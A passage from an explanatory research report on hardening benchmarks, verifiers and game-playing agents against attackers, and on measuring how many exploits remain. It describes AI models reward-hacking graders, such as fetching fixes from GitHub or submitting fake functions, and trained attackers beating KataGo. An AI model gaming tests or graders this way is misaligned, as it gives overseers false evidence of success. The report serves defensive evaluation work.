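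Vinyals and colleagues removed parts of the design and found that both types of exploiter made the main agents stronger and the league harder to exploit. Agents trained by self-play without the saved opponents were rated almost as highly, but were more likely to lose to their own earlier versions. A rating against current opponents would have hidden most of that difference.

AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the top human league, with all three races. It played anonymously on the public server, so its opponents could not practise against a frozen copy or study it for weeks. The result is strong evidence of skill but weak evidence of how AlphaStar would fare against an attacker trained to beat it, since KataGo had also beaten strong opponents before anyone trained an attacker that could defeat it. The exploiters in AlphaStar's training league were not held-out attackers either, because AlphaStar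 had trained against them.

### Attacking agents trained in a population

In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) ran the missing test on a small scale. They trained an agent against a population of opponents that differed only in their random starting weights, then froze the agent and trained new attackers against it. For comparison, they also attacked agents trained by ordinary self-play.

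In one game, a version of Lanctot and colleagues' laser tag, the defenders trained for 25 million steps. Attackers needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to start beating a self-play agent, and almost twice as many to start beating an agent trained against 80 opponents. Training against more opponents generally gave more protection, but each additional opponent added less.

The protection didn't last against attackers that kept training. They eventually beat the population-trained agents on average, while attackers facing self-play agents became less successful over time. Czempin and Gleave suspect that training against self-play agents was less stable. Some self-play agents also resisted attack well without population training, so individual results varied a lot around the average.

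The second game, Simple Push, is about reaching a target that only one player knows. A population of two opponents was enough, and larger ones gave no clear benefit. To win, attackers needed at least as many training steps as the defender, and even with twice as many they won only narrowly. Czempin and Gleave attribute this to Simple Push having only a handful of broad strategies, so two opponents already cover most of them, while laser tag allows many more variations.

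If that is right, the size of the population a developer needs depends on how many distinct strategies a game contains, and the cyclic attack alone has many variants. The amount of computing would also be a problem. If each of 80 opponents trained for as long as the agent, the total would be 81 times what the agent needs alone. For the May 2024 KataGo network, that would be about 3.4 million GPU-days instead of roughly 41,500. A more selective population might need far less, and Czempin and Gleave suggest training opponents to be as different from each other as possible.

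More sophisticated population methods don't automatically do better. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph et al., 2025) compared training methods on games small enough for exploitability to be calculated exactly. Methods based on fictitious play, and on the idea behind policy-space response oracles, did not outperform simpler reinforcement learning with well-chosen settings. These games are tiny compared with Go or StarCraft, where variety among opponents may matter more. Unlike any of the Go tests, though, an exact calculation cannot miss an exploit because an attacker got stuck.

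## What the cases share, where they differ, and how to recognise overfitting to the tester

Researchers who work on benchmarks, regulations, reward models, classifiers and games have all run versions of the same experiment. They hardened something against one attacker, then tested the result against a different attacker or a later version of the first.

| Case | What changed | Attacker during hardening | Later attacker | Could the later attacker adapt? | Result |
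|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench, blind loop | Verifier code | Gemini 3 Flash, blind | Claude Opus 4.7, blind | No | Attack success stayed at 61% |
| Terminal Bench, separate grader | Verifier code and the files it receives | GPT-5.6-Luna, verifier-aware | Claude Opus 5 | Yes | Blind success fell from 69.9% to 12.1%, verifier-aware from 99.3% to 63.1% |
| Simulated regulations | Written rules | Small language model in training | The same model, still training | Yes | New loopholes kept appearing, with lower scores |
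| Learned reward model | Preference data | Policy in training | New policy of the same kind | Yes | Much less overoptimization, but never none |
| OpenSWE environments | Project history | Avalon-M1-Mini in training | The same model, still training | Yes | 24 of 66 sessions fetched the project or the fix from GitHub |
| Classifier, one-step training | Network weights | FGSM | PGD, 50 steps | Yes | 0% accuracy under attack |
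| Classifier, many-step training | Network weights | PGD | AutoAttack | Yes | 44% accuracy under attack, close to the 46% first reported |
| KataGo, rule against early passing | Hard-coded rule | Attacker that exploited early passes | Newly trained attacker | Yes | Old attack won no games, new cyclic attack won 97% |
| KataGo, hand-made positions | Training positions | Known attacks | Retrained cyclic attacker | Yes | Attacker won 75% at 4,096 visits |
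| KataGo, nine rounds | Network weights | A new attacker each round | The ninth attacker | Yes | Attacker won 42% at 65,536 visits |
| AlphaStar | Network weights | Exploiters in its league | Human players online | Hardly | Grandmaster rank, with no trained attacker in the test |

The percentages measure different things, so they show the direction of each result but not which systems are safer. The rows for regulations and OpenSWE don't show how a different optimizer would have done.

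### Why the results differ

Several of the largest improvements came from structural fixes. KataGo's rule against early passing stopped every version of the first attack. On KernelBench, Zeng and colleagues used a separate grader and outside timing, which cut GPT-5.6-Sol's blind success rate from 85.5% to zero before any patching.

However, a structural fix protects only against exploits that depend on what it removes. The next attacker beat KataGo by capturing rings, and Sol still succeeded in 96.9% of attempts on KernelBench when it could read the verifier.

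The line between a patch and a structural fix is also less sharp than the terms suggest. When Zeng and colleagues let their fixer shorten the list of files that reach the grader, the loop cut verifier-aware Opus 5's success on Terminal Bench from 96.1% to 63.1%. When they stopped the fixer from doing this, success fell only to 86.6%, so roughly 70% of the loop's improvement depended on shortening the list.

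A bounded set of options helps if the tester can search it well. PGD seems to find changes to an image that are close to the worst allowed, and classifiers trained against it have kept most of their robustness for years. Go is bounded too, but no attacker can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible games, and KataGo kept losing to new versions of one trick. Nobody can list all the options for programs and laws.

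The value of an informed tester is the best measured of these differences, because Zeng and colleagues repeated their loop and changed only whether the hacker could read the verifier. After the loop in which the hacker couldn't read it, Opus 5 with access to the verifier hacked it almost as successfully as before any patching.

Updating the defender has a more mixed record. An attacker can make as many attempts against a frozen specification as its resources allow, and in debate training a frozen critic was no better than none. But the simulated regulators responded to every loophole, and new ones still kept appearing because the rewards stayed the same. Updates seem to help most when they bring in outside information.

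These explanations are all tentative because the cases differ in many ways at once. For example, KataGo's attackers trained for hundreds of GPU-days, whereas Opus 5 had three attempts per task. The coding results might look more like the Go results if someone trained an attacker on the hardened verifiers.

### Signs of overfitting

Six signs suggest that a specification resists its tester more than it resists attack in general.

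- The tester's success rate falls, but an unrelated attacker's does not. The blind loop on KernelBench ended when its own hacker failed, and Claude Opus 4.7 still succeeded as often as before.
- Old exploits fail while a fresh search succeeds. On SETA, separating the grader cut GPT-5.6-Sol's success with published exploits as hints from 93.1% to 3.0%. Without hints, it still succeeded in 46.9% of attempts.
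- A little more training restores the attack. An attacker needed less than 1% of the compute behind KataGo's May 2024 network to start beating it again.
- The patches name surface features. In the simulated patent rules, a cap on lawsuits per drug left manufacturers free to bring fewer, longer ones.
- A better-informed tester continues long after the first one stopped. On KernelBench, the blind hacker gave up after two iterations without shared defences and five with them, while the informed hacker with shared defences was still finding exploits after 14.
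- Legitimate solutions begin to fail. One KernelBench verifier stopped nearly every attack by rejecting every honest kernel as well.

The SETA result shows that a replay can mislead developers. The hints apparently sent Sol towards exploits that no longer worked, so testing only with published exploits would have underestimated Sol's success rate by a factor of about 15.

Checking for the first three signs requires a new attack, but a developer can look for the last two in records of the hardening, if the hardening included an informed tester and honest solutions. Reading the patches takes even less work. None of the signs is conclusive. A better-informed tester may be finding holes that an optimizer can't reach without reading the code, and honest solutions can also fail because a stricter check has caught a real mistake in them.

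### What thirty clean attempts prove

If a tester has the same chance p of success on every attempt, the probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% confidence upper limit on the tester's success rate. The limit is close to 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. It is about 10% after 30 failures and about 1% after 300.

The loop in the first KernelBench study ended after three failures, which are too few for this shortcut. The exact formula gives an upper limit of 63%. Zeng and colleagues found 295 tasks across three benchmarks that blind Opus 5 could exploit at first. After hardening, 201 of them withstood three attempts each. This is good evidence that the tasks improved on average, but Opus 5 might still succeed more than half the time on any one of the 201.

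Screening many environments adds to the uncertainty. If the tester's true success rate is 10% in each of 1,000 environments, about 42 of them will survive 30 attempts by luck. The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent, which they aren't if the hacker reads the record of its earlier failures.

Even a very tight limit applies only to the tester, as the example with exploits A to E showed.

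*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) gives a real example from a benchmark of scientific tasks. A coding agent had up to an hour per task to study what the grader might check and try several kinds of attack, without reading the tests. It failed on all 61 tasks it finished, which puts its average success rate below about 5%.

Rajan then took correct outputs for 40 of the tasks, corrupted them in simple ways such as scaling, shuffling or adding noise, and submitted them to the real graders. Five graders accepted a clearly wrong output. One checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table, so it gave full marks even when the locations of the optimum were missing. The agent had attacked four of these five graders without success.

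### Estimating what both searchers missed

A second searcher can give a rough idea of how many exploits remain. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations. They mark the animals they catch, then check how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

Suppose one searcher finds 20 exploits and another finds 15, with 12 in common. The first searcher found 12 of the second's 15, or 80%. If the two searched independently, the first probably found about 80% of all the exploits, so the total is about 20 / 0.8 = 25. In general, the estimate is

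N = n₁ × n₂ / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers found and m is the number in common. Together the two searchers found 23 exploits, so about two remain. If they had only three exploits in common, the estimate would be 20 × 15 / 3 = 100. They would have found 32 between them, leaving about 68.

A small overlap makes the estimate unstable. The estimate would be 150 with two exploits in common instead of three, and 75 with four. The developer also has to decide when two exploits are the same. Matching them by mechanism rather than by exact method gives a larger overlap, and therefore a smaller estimated total.

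The assumption of independence matters more. Suppose there are 100 exploits, but both searchers have the same habits and only look where 25 of them are. If they search independently within that area, they should again find about 12 in common, and the estimate will again be 25, because the other 75 don't affect the calculation. Shared habits inflate the overlap and make the estimate too low. Searchers with opposite specialities overlap less, which can make the estimate too high.

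Exploits that are easy for everyone also inflate the overlap. Software engineers have used capture-recapture to estimate the number of bugs in a program. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) lists versions of the method that account for differences in how easy bugs are to find and how good testers are at finding them. In its worked example, six batches of reports contain 12 different bugs, seven of them in only one batch, and the predicted total is 24. Even the versions that account for these differences leave out bugs that no tester could ever find.

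A single tester's record can support a related estimate. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) divides the number of bugs seen exactly once by the total number of encounters. On average, the result is slightly higher than the share of encounters that would involve a bug not yet seen. In a simulation with 20 equally common bugs and 25 encounters, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true share averaged 27.7%. A developer could apply this to a tester's successful attacks to judge whether that tester is still likely to produce new exploits, but the estimate, like the rule of three, describes only that tester.

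Recent data on language models show how far shared habits can distort such estimates. Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, had 24 combinations of model and software search one production codebase for security flaws that were not yet public. They confirmed 265 flaws. Two runs of the best combination found 60.4% of these, and 14.3% were found by only one model.

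The study also compared two runs of each model, dividing the number of flaws found in both runs by the number found in either. The results ranged from 0.35 to 0.83. No combination found more than 60.4% of the flaws that the study confirmed, but at the highest overlap, a developer using capture-recapture would conclude that almost none were left. If each run found 100 flaws, the runs would share about 91 and find about 109 between them. Capture-recapture would estimate a total of about 110, leaving only one to find.

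### How often people find the same vulnerability

Governments need to know how often different searchers find the same software vulnerability, because an agency that keeps one secret is betting that nobody else will find it. Security researchers have therefore measured this overlap.

In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) collected more than 2,600 vulnerabilities and looked for ones that more than one party had independently reported. The rediscovery rate was 12.7% overall, 10.8% for the Chrome browser, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for the Android phone operating system. A 2005 study of Microsoft's security bulletins had found a rate of just under 8%.

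The rates for Chrome and Firefox were higher in the first version of the study. Many of the duplicates in Chrome's records came from Google's automated testing, and other duplicates were repeat reports from one person, so Herr and colleagues removed them. A developer who compares exploits from several runs of one model faces the same problem, because repeated finds by one searcher can look like separate finds by two.

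RAND, a research institute, instead studied vulnerabilities that their discoverers had kept private. According to CyberScoop, RAND found that other people had discovered about 5.7% of a stockpile of these vulnerabilities after a year, and 40% after 14 years.

Ablon, Herr and colleagues point out in *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* that a low collision rate has two possible explanations. Vulnerabilities may be so dense that two searchers seldom find the same one, or so hard to find that few searchers find any. Patching the known exploits in a specification hardly helps if exploits are dense, but if they are hard to find, most optimizers may not find the remaining ones for a long time.

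Rediscovery rates also depend on how many people are looking, and for how long. More than 60% of rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first disclosure, possibly because a fix then removed the flaw before others could find it. The rates therefore can't be used directly in the capture-recapture formula.

Language models seem to have increased the overlap. In the mailing-list discussion *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Greg KH (2026) says that Linux kernel developers get duplicate reports from different groups within the few days it takes to merge a fix. Bagnall (2026) estimates in the same discussion that "maybe a third" of valid security bugs in Samba, a file-sharing program, are reported more than once. But the invalid reports all seem to be wrong in different ways.

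Shared habits would explain this, since many of the groups presumably use the same few models. But there are probably also more people searching, which would produce more duplicates even if each searched differently. These are impressions from busy maintainers, and nobody has yet repeated the 2017 study on recent reports.

### Attackers from another model family

If models from one family tend to miss the same things, a developer should get more from adding a different model than from running the same one again. In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) tested this on 95 vulnerabilities that one company's AI system had found in open-source projects. They gave ten small or inexpensive models the affected files and asked them to find the flaws.

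Four passes by the best model found 65 of the 95 flaws and cost $128. One pass by each of the four leading models found 68 on average, so variety helped a little even though three of the models were weaker. Twelve passes split among three cheap models found 70 for $66, about half as much.

Using a variety of models has limits too. When the models also had a short briefing on the code, all ten found 21 of the 95 flaws, and none found 11 of the others. Nine of those 11 were in C, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand. An AI system had originally found every flaw in the benchmark, so the benchmark probably leaves out flaws that such systems tend to miss.

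The strength of the attacker can matter more than its family. Rajan attacked 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair problems, with two Anthropic models. Claude Sonnet 4 exploited 22.4% of the tasks, while the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged 57.8% over three runs. Those runs exploited 28, 29 and 28 tasks, but not always the same ones, and together they covered 35. Rajan therefore recommends naming the attacker when reporting such a rate, and repeating the attack.

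A held-out attacker can find something useful quickly. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind, spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks. Rajan then had Sonnet 5.5 attempt each of 100 sampled tasks twice, once blind and once with the tests visible, and it exploited 23 of them.

Ordinary models don't always cheat when a task allows it. On another benchmark, DeepSWE, the same kind of attack exploited 9 of 112 tasks. When Rajan checked 1,344 passing submissions from the benchmark's five highest-scoring models, a strict review by language models confirmed only 12 as wrong. Both counts are lower bounds, and the number of exploitable tasks matters more to a developer who plans to train on them.

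A held-out attacker also stops being held out once developers patch the exploits it found, so the next test needs a different one. Developers who have only two or three strong attackers should therefore save one for the final test.

### Planted exploits

A developer can also plant exploits, much as the lawyers did for *Legal Zero-Days*, and count how many the tester finds. Because the developer knows how many were planted, this method doesn't assume two independent searchers. If the tester finds 35% of the planted exploits and 14 real ones, there are probably about 14 / 0.35 = 40 real ones in total. This works only if the planted exploits are about as hard to find as the real ones.

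The planted exploits should include types that the tester has not encountered before. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Each type has its own flawed verifier, which runs alongside a secure one. A submission that passes only the flawed verifier is probably an exploit, though some are genuine attempts at the problem with a bug that the flawed verifier missed.

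The researchers fine-tuned models on examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on the other 13. Two models, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, found about 35% of the new exploits when told to look for them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still used about 25%, while Qwen used fewer than 5%. A developer who had only watched Qwen work without the instruction would have concluded that the verifiers had hardly any exploitable flaws.

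Fine-tuning mostly made the models more reliable at exploits they could already find, so training a tester on past exploits may not teach it to find new ones. Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, however, learned to replace a function with a fake one only after fine-tuning, though no training example used that trick.

The 35% may well be too high for real environments, because EleutherAI put hints in the problem descriptions that made it possible to deduce every exploit. Writing realistic flaws without such hints takes expert time. People can also plant only the kinds of flaws they have thought of, and they have to remember to remove them afterwards.

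### Rerunning the exploit

All of these checks depend on knowing whether an attack succeeded and whether a patch stopped it. Many hardening projects use a language model to judge this. Rajan's audit also did when it first appeared in June 2026, and its main figures changed after Rajan reran the attacks and repairs.

The first version reported that Sonnet 4 could exploit 14 of the 49 tasks, or 28.6%. In three of those tasks, the only passing submissions were the correct fix, so the figure dropped to 11 tasks, or 22.4%. The problem was worse with Sonnet 5.5, a stronger attacker that had to cheat without seeing the fix, as 31% of its passing "exploits" were the correct solution.

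The repairs held up much less well. The first version reported that 9 of 11 tasks had been repaired successfully, but three of the 11 had never been exploitable. The judge rated seven of the other eight repairs as successful, and running the new tests confirmed one of those seven.

A new test is useful if it accepts the correct fix and rejects the exploit. Running the tests could settle 61 of the judge's verdicts that a test blocked an exploit, and 31 of those verdicts were right. Of the other 30, the test rejected the correct fix in 14 and accepted both the fix and the exploit in 16. Rajan also checked tests before they reached the judge, and 65 of the 105 with a clear result rejected the correct fix.

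Rerunning everything exposed two faults in the audit's own software. Some repairs had targeted the wrong exploits, because a later run had overwritten the file that listed the right ones. One program also applied the parts of a patch that fitted, dropped the rest and ran the tests anyway. Neither fault produced an error message.

The model calls for the SWE-bench checks cost $14.36, and the tests took a few hours of computing. At that price, there is little reason to rely on a judge where running a program can settle the question. Execution can't settle every case, because a submission that behaves differently from the reference fix may still be valid. When Rajan counts only differences on inputs that the task description mentions, the rate for Sonnet 4 falls from 22.4% to 8.2%.

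Other researchers continue to cite the old figure. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, give it as 28.5%.

### Testing a verifier without an attacker

Arunkumar and colleagues did not need a tester because they chose a task small enough to solve exactly. A policy allows or blocks a request according to ten features, such as the user's role, and a language model has to explain which features decided the outcome. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can compute the correct reasons for every decision.

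They weakened the exact verifier in several ways and, before training anything, measured how often each version ranked the worse of two explanations higher. One version checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision. It got 20.8% of comparisons wrong because it didn't penalise irrelevant features.

A model trained on that verifier learned to cite nearly every feature. Late in training, one explanation named eight features when three had decided the outcome. The verifier's score reached 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The direction of the verifier's errors and how often it chose wrongly together predicted which kind of failure each training run would produce, but the amount of damage varied too much between repeated runs to predict.

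A developer with a program that computes the true score could usually train on that score directly, so this method can't replace attackers in most environments. It is more useful for learning which verifier shortcuts are dangerous before developers use them in tasks where nobody can compute the true score. In these experiments, a verifier that gave too much credit for something the model could easily do more of was much worse than one that failed to distinguish clearly between similar features.
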